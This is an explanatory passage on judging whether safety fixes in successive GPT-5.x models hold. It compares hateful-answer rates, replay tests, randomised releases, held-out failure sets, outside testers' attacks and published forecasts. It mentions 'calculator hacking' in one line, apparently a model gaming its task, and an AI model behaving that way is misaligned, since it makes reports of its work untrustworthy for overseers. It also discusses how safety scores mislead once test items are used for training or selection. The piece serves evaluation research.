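The rate of hateful answers fell by more than half between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then returned to slightly above its earlier level in GPT-5.4, the next model in the series. With samples of about 200,000 conversations or more, swings this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. A lower rate in one release is therefore not enough to show that a fix will last. Help with non-violent crime, by contrast, became rarer in every release.

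These data don't link any of the changes to a particular fix. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.2 to avoid hateful content, or the fall in hateful answers may have been a side effect of something else. Much of the fall may also have come from changes in what people were asking. When the researchers replayed the same GPT-5.1 conversations with both models, GPT-5.1 gave 37.9 hateful answers per 100,000 and GPT-5.2 gave 27.6. That is a fall of about 27%, compared with 53% in real use.

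The developer could use the same method to test a fix, replaying one set of conversations with and without it and comparing the failure rates. This removes the effect of changes in the conversations, but the other weaknesses of replay remain.

A randomised release would be better still. Half of the users would get the fixed version and half the old one for a couple of weeks. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a fix had halved GPT-5.4's rate of hateful answers, the developer would need roughly 120,000 answers from each group, which a company of OpenAI's size could easily collect. But a randomised release would be hard to justify for a dangerous fault, because the developer would knowingly leave half of the users with it.

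### When a failure becomes a test item

A sensible developer adds each failure to the tests that every later model must pass, which makes the same fault less likely to return unnoticed. But once developers use those tests to train or choose models, a good score stops being independent evidence that the models are safe.

The hate figures look like an example. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, the share of unsafe answers on the difficult prompts fell by half, from 11.7% to 5.7%, while the rate of hateful answers in use more than tripled. Each percentage point on the difficult prompts corresponded to about one hateful answer per 100,000 in use for GPT-5, and about seven for GPT-5.4. Similarly, GPT-5.4 made no errors on the prompts about non-violent crime, but gave 11.4 unsafe answers of that kind per 100,000 in use.

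The figures don't prove that this is the cause. The paper doesn't say whether OpenAI trained its models on these prompts or similar ones, and changes in what people ask could have the same effect. Tests with the difficult prompts also correctly predicted the direction of all three changes in hateful content, and for graphic violence both measures nearly doubled over the whole period.

Even if nobody trains on a test, its scores can become misleading when a developer uses them to choose which version to release. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a model, each of which fails on 10% of some kind of request, and releases the one that does best on 100 old failures. If the versions fail on different requests, the winner will typically have a failure rate of 4% or 5% on the test by luck alone, but it will still fail on 10% of these requests in use.

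Choosing test items because an old model failed on them also favours any new model. Two models can be equally safe overall but fail on different requests, so a test made entirely of one model's failures will make the other look far better. In PatchBench, 241 of the 309 distinct prompts appear in only one of the eight models' sets of failures. This is partly because the researchers kept only 50 failures per model, but it still suggests that a new model's worst failures may be on prompts outside the old model's set.

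### What independent checks add and cost

The easiest remedy is a held-out test, which the developer can make by setting aside some of the reported failures and their variants at random. If the model then passes, that shows the fix covers failures it wasn't built from. However, the developer can't use these failures to improve the fix, and the set is usually small. If a model passes on all of 40 held-out failures, its true failure rate on that kind of request could still be about 7%. The set also becomes less useful with reuse, because a developer who changes the fix after a bad result has begun to use the set for training. PatchBench already has this problem, since its failures are public and anyone can train on them. Generating fresh variants is easy, but finding new failures for each new model takes manual work.

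Outside testers choose their own items and have less reason than the developer to want the fix to pass. Their main difficulty is access. Forecasts from public conversations, like those that Williams and colleagues made with WildChat, are too inaccurate to confirm that a fix has halved a failure rate, but they might be accurate enough to check a claim that it cut the rate a hundredfold. When outside testers report successful attacks to the developer, as they should, those attacks become ordinary test items, and the testers have to find new ones next time.

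A published forecast commits the developer to a claim before the result is known. For a fix, the developer might predict that hateful answers will fall from 39 to below 10 per 100,000, and name the grader, the sample and the dates. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4, with a measurement period from 7 to 21 days after release. The developer can't then switch to a more flattering measure or period. But a correct forecast doesn't prove that the fix caused the fall, and the result is known only after people have used the new version. Outsiders must also trust the company's count unless someone else can inspect the conversations. And the company has to be willing to publish a number that may prove embarrassing, like OpenAI's forecast that calculator hacking had almost gone.
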